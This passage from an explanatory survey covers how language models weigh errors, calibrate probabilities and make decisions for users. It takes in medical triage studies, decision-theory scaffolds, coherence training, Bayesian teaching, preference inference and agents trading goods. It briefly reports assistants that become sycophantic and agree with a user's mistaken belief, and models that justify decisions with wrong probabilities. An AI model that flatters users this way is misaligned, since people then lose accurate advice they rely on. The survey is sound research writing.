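Yamin and colleagues recovered these default ratios for six models, each at three levels of reasoning, using all 1,248 cases. The defaults placed moderate to strong emphasis on avoiding missed emergencies, varying between models and with how much the same model reasoned. A hospital that changes a model's reasoning setting to save money may therefore change which patients the model sends to the emergency department.

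These ratios may be misleading because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. A model that consistently understates the probability of an emergency will seem more cautious than it is.

### Stating the ratio in the prompt

The researchers next stated in the prompt how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit. They tried seven ratios, from 100 times as bad to one hundredth as bad. With ratios of 5 and 10, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. On the larger set, it caught roughly 30% more, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

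Not every model followed the instruction equally well:

| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | followed it |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | barely changed their threshold |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at extreme ratios |

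Giving the models the probability threshold instead of the ratio produced similar results.

The prompts were more technical than most users' instructions. They listed a numerical cost for each error, described the model as trained in decision analysis, and instructed it to minimise expected cost. A parent who writes "I'd rather be safe than sorry" gives a model much less information, and this experiment doesn't show how a model would translate such a remark into a threshold.

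A hospital can also apply the threshold itself. It would ask the model only for a probability, then use a sample of cases reviewed by its own doctors to find the threshold that gives the lowest total of errors, weighted by the ratio it wants. This can correct for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. If a model always stated half the correct probability, a hospital with a ratio of 5 would find a best threshold of about 0.083 instead of 0.167. The method still depends on the model ranking patients well, and the hospital would have to recheck the threshold whenever its patients or the model changed.

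### How much do unstated values explain?

Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the product's under-triage came from an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals, more than from poor diagnosis. Some of the original evidence fits this. In borderline cases where the physicians accepted either an emergency visit or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, the product chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. Its remark about the lack of proof in the asthma case also suggests a high threshold for emergency referral. If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a 1-in-11 chance of respiratory failure would justify sending the patient in.

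But a high threshold alone can't explain the product's record. Suppose the product ranked patients by risk and referred everyone above a single threshold. Each of the 52% of emergencies it missed would then rank below each of the 10% of non-emergencies it referred. At least 0.52 × 0.10, or about 5%, of all pairs of an emergency and a non-emergency would therefore be in the wrong order. The AUROC could then be at most about 0.95, and only if the product ranked every other pair correctly. That is the bottom of the range that the models achieved. So the product probably either ranked patients less well than GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities do or didn't apply one threshold consistently. The researchers note that it caught fewer emergencies than those probabilities imply at the same false-alarm rate.

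The results also suggest that the product misjudged the asthma cases. It sent 27 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases to the emergency department but only 4 of the 32 asthma cases. If it gave a missed emergency the same weight in both illnesses, it must have rated the asthma patient as less likely to need emergency care. Giving missed emergencies more weight relative to unnecessary visits might have changed the advice, but so might a better assessment of asthma.

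The improvement after stating a cost ratio is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Lowering a referral threshold usually increases both correct referrals and false alarms, but GPT-5-mini's false alarms on the main set did not increase. The prompt also included instructions to consider probabilities and expected costs, which may have helped the model use information it already had, apart from any change in how it weighed the two kinds of error. Testing a prompt with the same decision-analysis advice but no cost ratio would help separate these effects.

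Nobody can settle the question by rerunning the original product, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI never published its instructions or exact configuration. The product's decisions agreed more closely with those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning than with those of the other models. But the product had four options while the models in the reanalysis had two, and choosing a doctor's visit within two days over the emergency department is a different decision from answering "no" to an emergency visit.

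The reanalysis gives good evidence that several models can rank these cases well, and that telling models how much worse one kind of error is than the other changes what most of them recommend. It gives weaker evidence about why ChatGPT Health failed. Unstated priorities probably contributed, but we don't know how much.

### From vignettes to patients

The vignettes supply information that patients often leave out. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an Oxford experiment in which people received a medical scenario and consulted an AI tool about it. Only 43% then made the right decision about what to do. One participant wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the tool directed them to an emergency room. Another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, and the tool recommended aspirin and staying home.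 Better weighing of missed emergencies against unnecessary visits helps little if the user omits the symptom that makes an emergency likely.

Vignettes can also make an assistant look worse than it is, because a real patient can answer a question or take a measurement and report back. They also don't show whether a person follows the advice. A single case such as this one can reveal one way an assistant can fail, but not how many users received bad advice or came to harm.

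OpenAI has since replaced the model. In July 2026 it opened the health features to adults in the United States, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs or referrals in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in answers from older models or other physicians. It doesn't give a rate of missed emergencies or false alarms, so we can't use it to judge how the new product balances the two errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a better test, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance so that a model can ask questions before it gives advice. Running that test with and without stating how bad a missed emergency is relative to a false alarm would show how much the questions and the stated ratio each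 matter.

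## Trials of methods that make models decide better

A model can decide badly because its probabilities are wrong, because it weighs outcomes differently from its user, because it combines the two incorrectly, or because it doesn't notice that it lacks something it needs. Stating a cost ratio, as in the triage experiments, mainly addresses how a model weighs outcomes. Researchers have also tried guiding models through the steps of decision theory, changing their instructions, and training them further.

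### DeLLMa: decision theory as a procedure

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built software that takes a model through a decision in four steps. One of their test problems asks which fruit a farmer should plant to earn the most next year:

1. List the unknowns. The model names factors that could affect revenue, such as climate and demand, and a few possible values for each. Ten factors with three values each would give 3^10 = 59,049 possible states.
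2. Forecast them. The model rates each value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The software converts the ratings into probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
3. Build a utility function. The software draws random states using these probabilities and pairs each state with every fruit. The model ranks the pairs in batches by how well they meet the farmer's goal, and a statistical method turns the rankings into utilities.
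4. Maximise expected utility. The software averages each fruit's utilities over the sampled states and picks the fruit with the highest average.

A user can check each step and, for example, reject a forecast of drought. But the second step leaves out links between factors. A drought, for instance, can both shrink the harvest and raise prices.

The third step has a deeper problem, because a ranking shows which outcome is better but not by how much. Suppose pears would earn $10,000 in every state, while avocados would earn $9,000 in two thirds of states and $20,000 in the rest. Avocados would earn an average of $12,667, which is more than pears. But if the three amounts, from lowest to highest, are given utilities of 0, 1 and 2 that reflect only their order, pears score 1 and avocados average 0.67, so the software picks pears. In practice, the model's rankings vary, and they may be more consistent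 when the difference between outcomes is large, so the utilities can retain some information about size.

### What the farming and stock tests measured

Liu and colleagues made 120 problems from seven fruits, one for every combination of two or more. The model was given prices and yields from a 2021 US government report and had to choose a fruit. Its choice counted as correct if that fruit had the highest price times yield the following year. In another 120 problems, the model was given two years of monthly prices for up to seven shares and had to choose the one that would gain the most in December 2023.

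Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, later ran the same problems with GPT-4o and a procedure of their own. The table combines results from both studies:

| Method | Correct on fruit | Correct on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| o1-preview, plain prompt | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 with DeLLMa, best result | 73.3% | 64.2% |
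| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o with DeLLMa, two versions | 27.5% and 44.2% | 34.2% and 26.7% |
| GPT-4o with DecisionFlow | 76.7% | 64.7% |

The 120 problems provide much less evidence than 120 independent problems would. Every answer depends on how the seven fruits ranked in a single year, and the best fruit appears in 63 of the problems, so one lucky guess about that fruit would be enough to get more than half of them right. The share problems depend in the same way on a single month. GPT-4's training data may also have included the fruit results, since they date from 2022 and this version of the model dates from November 2023.

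The forecasts themselves contributed little to GPT-4's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities in a smaller run on the fruit problems, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. Any real benefit for GPT-4 therefore probably came from comparing the fruits across the same imagined futures. Claude 3's accuracy fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%.

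### Do newer models still need the steps?

DeLLMa made GPT-4o worse on average than a plain prompt did. DecisionFlow helped GPT-4o a lot, although it doesn't sample possible futures. In DecisionFlow, the model lists the relevant attributes of each option, weights them, drops the unimportant ones and adds up the rest. Its high score depends on the same one year and one month of data, so it may not hold elsewhere.

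DeLLMa also suits single choices better than long plans. *PlanU* (2025) reports that, with the small model Mistral-7B, DeLLMa beat ordinary step-by-step prompting on two-step block-stacking tasks but got much worse as the number of steps grew. DeLLMa treats a whole plan as one choice, so it can't respond to what happens along the way.

An aid that helps one model can harm another. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a problem in which competing sellers choose where to locate. An aid called "commitment scaffolding" raised a standard model's score by 0.21 and lowered a reasoning model's by 0.63. Another, "principled separation", raised the reasoning model's score by 0.31 and lowered the standard model's by 0.40.

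To find out what recent models still get wrong, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave them lists of past cases from which they could work out the probability for a new case. The researchers then divided the extra expected cost of each decision into two parts:

extra cost = loss from a wrong probability + loss from not acting on the stated probability.

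Suppose a student has a 0.12 chance of dropping out, so the expected loss is 88 for support and 120 for waiting. A model that waits adds 32 to the expected loss. This increase comes entirely from the wrong probability if the model stated 0.05, and entirely from the choice of action if it stated 0.12.

When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly mistake at any of nine cost ratios. With five features, most of the losses of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from wrong probabilities. This may have been partly because the models assumed a different link between features and outcomes than the researchers did. GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the better action only 87–90% of the time even when the prompt stated the probability. A procedure that does the arithmetic would therefore do little for a reasoning model on problems like these, but better forecasts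 could still help.

### Telling a model to be rational

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 to act as "a rational investor who makes decisions using the 'expected utility' framework". The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the second gain was only weakly significant. These gains are small given that the models made the typical human mistake more than half the time on many preference questions. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

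Longer instructions did no better. On three questions based on prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. When the researchers tried a summary of the human errors that Kahneman and Tversky described, with an instruction to avoid them, rational answers fell by about 29 points.

Bini and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to process. The models may instead have copied the summary's description of what people usually choose, despite the warning. Either way, a warning about a bias can strengthen it. Newer reasoning models may respond differently, and they already do most of the calculation that the four-step prompt required.

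A role prompt may make a model more likely to calculate, but it adds no facts about the decision, such as how bad a missed dropout is.

### Training models to act on their own probabilities

Yamin and colleagues, whose study supplied the dropout example, trained six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Organisations use such models when they can't send data to an outside company or need cheap, fast answers.

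The researchers wrote 200 cases from 20 subject areas, including loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, which set decision thresholds between 0.09 and 0.91, and described each pair in eight ways. In one wording, the user can pay 100 for certain to avoid a loss of 600. In another, the user can take 100 for certain or wait for 600 that is paid only if the event happens. The threshold is 1/6 in both, so a model that gives the event the same probability each time should pay in the first wording if it waits in the second. Other wordings described insurance or bets, or gave only the relative cost of the two errors.

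Each model first stated a probability from the evidence alone. In a new session, it saw the payoffs and gave a probability and a decision together. Before training, a quarter to a half of the decisions the models made without reasoning contradicted the probability in the same answer. Larger models were hardly better. Seeing the payoffs also shifted the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, more than random variation would explain, even though payoffs are no evidence about whether a student will drop out.

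Each training example paired the model's own average probability with the action that follows from it. One version taught the model to give short answers, and the other taught it to write out the calculation. Short-answer training reduced contradictions in every model. It also carried over well to five subject areas left out of training, where the error rate for five of the six models was within 3 percentage points of the rate in the areas used in training.

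The training carried over less well to new ways of describing payoffs. When the researchers left out a whole class of wordings, such as both kinds of bet, the models still contradicted themselves in 16–43% of cases that used those wordings. Training on written calculations brought the error rate below 2% for the three strongest models on familiar wordings, but on unfamiliar classes, three models did worse than they had with a step-by-step prompt before training. They seem to have learned partly how to handle particular descriptions, not just the general rule.

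Short-answer training also reduced the shift in the probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12. The shift changed little with new wordings but was two to three times as large in new subject areas.

The benefit of training over a good prompt was smaller for stronger models. Step-by-step prompting alone reduced contradictions to 5–8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

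Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from half of the problems, replacing each removed sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as one saying that the intervention takes 45 minutes. The model had to say which costs were missing, if any, and to decide only if it had both.

Without reasoning, the untrained models identified the situation correctly in 11–43% of problems. Always answering that there was enough information would have scored 50%. Step-by-step prompts and worked examples raised accuracy, but never above 87%. After short-answer training, the smallest Gemma model scored 85% and the others at least 93%.

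Models given the same training made worse decisions on complete problems than models trained only on complete problems. The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first checks for missing costs and passes complete problems to the second, which calculates the decision. This pair got both parts right in 88–99% of problems for five of the six models.

The prompt made the task easier than ordinary conversation by listing the possible gaps and asking the model to pick one. In earlier experiments, models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it but rarely asked the user what it meant. The training also taught the models to name a missing cost but not to find out what it was.

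### Learning from a Bayesian model's guesses

Another form of training tries to improve the model's beliefs. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recommending one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds. The user had fixed preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, but the model saw only which flight the user chose each round. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People's accuracy rose from 39% to 47%, while Gemma 2 9B's stayed at 37%, little better than guessing.

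The researchers then trained Gemma in two ways. In one, it imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it imitated the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. Both versions trained only on flights, and the researchers also tested them on hotels and products from a simulated web shop:

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Flights, after five rounds | Hotels | Web shop |
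|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's answers | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on every task, though for Qwen the two kinds of training differed by only 3 points in the web shop. Hotels resemble flights because both have four numerical features. The web shop is a stronger test of transfer, since its products have long descriptions and nobody could easily write an exact Bayesian program for it.

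The Bayesian program's guesses teach a model better than the correct answers do, even though some of the guesses are wrong. Suppose the first round leaves a 60% chance that a user wants the cheapest flight and a 40% chance that they want the fastest. The Bayesian program always recommends the cheapest. The perfect assistant recommends the fastest to the 40% of users who want it, but nothing in the first round identifies those users. A model that imitates the perfect assistant's proportions will be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the Bayesian program. Qiu and colleagues expected the guesses to work better because they would teach the model to remain uncertain and update its beliefs.

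The results with 500 human users were less clear. The original models did well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. The models with Bayesian teaching did improve and outperformed the exact Bayesian program, which assumes that people always follow their preferences. But the taught models clearly beat the original ones only in some model families.

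Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined how the trained Gemma models reach their recommendations. They estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and calculated the best recommendation given those beliefs. For the model trained with Bayesian teaching, the calculated recommendations matched the ideal program's 86% of the time, and the model's own recommendations matched 84% of the time. The model therefore used its beliefs almost as well as possible, and most of its remaining error came from inaccurate beliefs. For the model trained on correct answers, the figures were 78% and 69%, so it left more of its information unused.

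### Better decisions without better beliefs

Sun and colleagues compared rewarding a model for accurate probabilities with rewarding it for good decisions. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented data, hail forecasts and clinical notes, all with known correct probabilities.

Rewarding a model for accurate probabilities improved its probabilities, but its decisions in separate sessions improved much less. Rewarding its decisions improved them but hardly changed its probabilities. Most of that improvement disappeared when the model had to state a probability first, so it seems to have learned to go straight from evidence to action. Rewarding both, on separate examples, improved both, whether or not the model was asked for them in the same conversation. Similar training of Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly the same results.

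The methods therefore repair different things:

| Method | Probabilities | What outcomes are worth | Choosing the action | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa | uses the model's own forecasts | inferred from the stated goal | software calculates it | lists unknowns but doesn't ask about them |
| "Rational investor" prompt | slightly better | not supplied | slightly more consistent | not tested |
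| Training for coherence | steadier, not shown to be more accurate | taken from the prompt | much better, less so in new wordings | much better after separate training |
| Bayesian teaching | better beliefs about the user | learned from the user's choices | better | not tested |
| Rewarding decisions only | hardly changed | taken from the prompt | better | not tested |
| Rewarding both | better | taken from the prompt | better | not tested |

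Only DeLLMa and Bayesian teaching are designed to infer what a user wants. DeLLMa uses a short description of the user's goal, which may leave out how the user feels about risk. With Bayesian teaching, a model learns from the user's choices and can learn mistakes in them as preferences.

### Can consistent answers hide wrong beliefs?

Training a model for coherence can make its decisions worse if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a student has a 0.24 chance of dropping out, but the model's stated probability is 0.02. At the true probability, waiting has an expected cost of 240 and offering support has an expected cost of 76. The stated probability implies waiting, but the untrained model offers support 40% of the time, so its average expected cost is 0.4 × 76 + 0.6 × 240 ≈ 174. After training, the model always waits, and the expected cost rises to 240.

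Such lucky contradictions do occur. Sun and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B stated a probability and then decided in the same conversation, its actions on the invented data were slightly better on average than its probabilities implied. In the medical tests by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, models' choices also contained information about who was ill that was missing from their stated probabilities. Training a model to act only on its stated probability could remove that information from its decisions without adding it to the probability.

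Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their methods measure coherence, not accuracy. They knew the real outcome of every case but deliberately kept the outcomes out of training. Comparing the Brier score and the average loss from decisions before and after training would show whether greater coherence made the model's predictions and decisions better or worse.

Coherence makes wrong beliefs easier to correct. If a model acts on the probabilities it states, a university can check them against its dropout records and raise them if they are too low, and the model's decisions will improve too. If the model doesn't act on them, the same adjustment may not change its decisions. Rewarding only the decisions can produce a model that decides well but justifies its decisions with wrong probabilities.

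## Delegating a decision: theory and experiments with users

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one person relies on another who knows things they don't, as a seller relies on an estate agent. The difficulty is usually that the agent also has its own interests. With an AI assistant, the problem arises even without such a conflict, because neither side has all of the other's information. The user knows what the outcomes are worth, and the assistant may know more about how likely they are.

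### An accurate assistant that chooses badly

Suppose a damp patch appears on a ceiling and the owner asks an assistant whether to call a plumber. An unnecessary visit costs 1 and an ignored leak costs 9. The assistant correctly estimates a 0.3 chance of a leak, but it tells the owner to wait because it recommends acting only when a problem is more likely than not. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, while calling has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. This owner should call whenever the chance of a leak is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

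The owner might do no better deciding alone. If they guess that the chance of a leak is 0.05, the expected cost by their estimate is 0.45 for waiting and 0.95 for calling, so they also wait. The owner has the right costs but the wrong probability, and the assistant has the right probability but the wrong costs, so either could correct the other's mistake by sharing a single number.

The owner may not notice that anything is wrong. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 lead to different advice only when the probability of a leak lies between them, so an owner who tests the assistant only on obvious leaks and condensation will see nothing wrong with its advice.

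One number is enough here because there are only two options and two possible errors. Someone deciding whether to move to another city would have to tell the assistant what they think of the salary, the schools, the weather and the distance from their parents, and they may not have worked this out themselves. The assistant may also fail to pass on what it knows. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) warns that assistants designed to be easy to use can end up agreeing with the user. If the owner writes that the patch is probably just condensation, an agreeable assistant may not question this.

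### Learning what someone wants from their choices

An assistant can also infer a user's values from what they chose in the past. It starts with a rule for how people choose, such as

chance of choosing option j = e^(Uⱼ) / Σₖ e^(Uₖ),

where Uⱼ is the utility of option j and the sum covers all the options. Under this rule, people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and slips become rarer as the difference grows. With two options whose utilities differ by 2, a person picks the better one 88% of the time. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the choices to the utilities that probably produced them.

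The result depends on how often the assistant expects people to slip. Suppose one shopper in five wants fast delivery enough to pay for it. A shop selects it in advance, and a shopper leaves it selected. Shoppers who want it do so 95% of the time. If the assistant assumes that the others do so only 5% of the time, the probability that this shopper wants fast delivery is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83.

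If 40% of the others actually overlook the box, the probability is only 0.37. An assistant that overestimates how careful people are will keep buying fast delivery for someone who probably doesn't want it. More purchases may not correct the error, because the same shopper can overlook the same box every time.

Assumptions about foresight also affect what an assistant infers from a user's choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an action's value depends on how far ahead the chooser plans and how they expect others to respond, even if their preferences stay the same. An employee who volunteers for extra work may be generous or hoping for a promotion. *More Than Irrational* (2025) proposes a method for estimating a user's memory limits and mistaken beliefs from their actions. An assistant using it could recognise that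 someone reopened a document because they forgot what it says, not because they enjoy reading it.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. They used 9,831 problems that at least 15 people each had already answered. The table compares the predictions with the gamble that has the higher expected payoff and with people's actual choices:

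| Source of the choices | Correlation with higher expected payoff | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

When the models reasoned, they predicted that people would almost always take the higher expected payoff. The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers compared one all-or-nothing prediction per problem with the share of people who chose each gamble. But the models gave similar results when asked to predict that share directly. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions of what people would choose.

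Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it instead of one. When GPT-4o reasoned, its ranking correlated at 0.95 with a Bayesian model that assumes nearly rational choosers, and at 0.97 with human participants' rankings. People also overestimate how rationally others choose, so an assistant's mistaken conclusions about someone may convince them. The test doesn't show that the models' conclusions were wrong, because the choices were made up rather than based on anyone's real preferences.

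Newer models have been tested on a different task, the "beauty contest" game. Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of the others, everyone picks 0. Real players pick higher numbers, so someone who expects perfect reasoning will guess too low. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated how rationally their human opponents would play. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), differences between models and people in such games have persisted across generations of models.

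A low number is weaker evidence than a wrong prediction about a gamble, because a model may just be repeating the textbook solution. These experiments also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, which mostly choose gambles by expected payoff. Those models would misjudge many users if they predicted a user's choice by working out what they would choose themselves.

### Choices between values that resist ranking

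Past choices can't reveal a preference that the user doesn't have. A user may have no preference between two options when neither is better but they aren't equally good either. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Wang (2026) argues that current AI agents can neither recognise nor settle such cases.

The argument starts from two ways designers make software pursue several goals at once. One method gives each goal a weight and adds up the scores. For any two options, either one scores higher or they tie, so this method cannot represent a hard choice. The other method lists every option that no alternative beats on every goal. Choosing between options on this list can be hard, but it can also be easy, as with a clean hotel and a filthy one that costs a dollar less.

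Wang describes three harmful consequences:

- Designers who want an agent to respect several values may find that no exact set of weights is correct, even if all the experts agree on the values.
- People may distrust an agent that finds nothing hard, as they would distrust a person who abandoned a sick parent for a cause without hesitating.
- Training on people's choices can mislead an agent. A traveller who books Lisbon may prefer it to Barcelona, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while thinking it over, and the booking looks the same in each case.

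Wang's suggested remedy is to give the agent several sets of weights and let it form a preference only when they all rank the same option first. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 9. With weights of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on architecture, Lisbon wins by 6.8 to 6.6. With equal weights, Barcelona wins by 7 to 6.5, so the agent marks the choice as hard. If Lisbon gets slightly cheaper and its price score rises to 8.2, the two sets of weights still produce different winners, as they should if the cities were not simply tied, since any improvement would break a tie. If the score rises to 10, Lisbon wins with both sets.

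A critic could reply that this remedy undermines the claim about optimisers, because if an agent can recognise hard choices by running several ordinary calculations, the problem is with designs that run only one. Wang accepts that this part of the problem may be solvable, but hasn't tested the remedy and expects it to be slower and more expensive.

The argument also applies less directly to language models, which don't add up weighted scores unless someone makes them. They can readily describe a choice as hard. Wang considers this a prediction of what people would say, made without weighing any real options. That may not matter to a user, as long as the model flags the choices that are hard. Wang's better objection is that records of human choices rarely distinguish hard choices from ties or ignorance, so a model trained on them may flag the wrong ones.

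Some philosophers deny this distinction. In their view, one option in a hard choice is better and we don't know which. An assistant should often ask the user in either case. But if the user has no preference, asking won't reveal one, and the assistant would do better to help them think than to press for an answer.

Wang illustrates hard choices with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. By thinking it through, the student can change what matters most to him and so come to prefer one option. Wang argues that AI agents can't revise their own goals in this way and that it might be dangerous if they could. An agent can instead choose at random, which is fine for picking a holiday, or hand the choice back to the user, which a self-driving car often can't do. Being unable to revise its goals is hardly a defect in an assistant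 that has time to ask, since most users would want to make such a choice themselves.

### How well people use AI advice

Users who keep the final say can apply values that the assistant has no information about, but they can also overrule it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options, this loss was 0.27.

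The result depended on who was better to begin with. One experiment in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across all the results, people and AI together scored 0.46 standard deviations above the better of the two when people were better alone, and 0.54 below when the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The comparison slightly understates how well the combination does, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, which one scores higher depends partly on luck.

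In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and they report results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Among the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

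Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites experiments that found each. In one, people who answered medical questions with AI help checked facts less and did worse. In another, some people rejected predictions from a model much more accurate than they were.

If people follow advice more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad, they accept more of both. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Changing the form of its advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Suppose there are two possible answers and someone follows 80% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. They will be correct 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. If they follow 90% of it, they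 will be correct 70% of the time, and if they follow all of it, they will be correct 75% of the time, the same as the AI. But someone who accepts 90% of the good advice and rejects half of the bad advice will be correct 80% of the time.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make users consider the evidence themselves and those that help users judge the system's reliability, through explanations or statements of confidence. The evidence for explanations is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis linked them to larger gains over people working alone. The larger gains may arise only because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right.

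Nearly all these experiments score performance against a standard that is the same for everyone. They support letting an AI decide a question such as whether a review is fake, if it is clearly better at it than the user, but they provide little evidence about choices that depend on what a particular user wants.

### Agents that buy and bargain

In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude models trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and was interviewed for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the models then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, and participants were broadly satisfied.

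The company also ran three other versions of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

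Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus. If they had chosen at random, 17 or more would have picked Opus about 17% of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether people could tell the difference. The participants were also volunteers who work for the company that makes the models.

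One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had predicted his taste correctly, but he had not told it that he owned the board and would never have thought to mention it.

A user's wording can also affect what an agent buys. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality. Some of this is sensible, since someone who calls a purchase a treat probably cares more about quality. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account also increased premium choices by 36%, which is harder to justify because the user could keep any unspent money either way. Extended reasoning didn't reliably reduce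 such effects.

With no hint, the models' choices were much closer to those they made for pleasure purchases. A user who just asks for a kitchen knife may therefore get a more expensive one than they would have picked. Sellers could also exploit this sensitivity to hints by wording their pages to suit the agents. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that models are easier to nudge than people.

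### Advice, approval, deferral and explicit premises

Servajean and Servajean distinguish AI systems that decide alone, decide jointly with a person, or only make recommendations. Designs for assistants fall along this range and differ in what the user still has to do.

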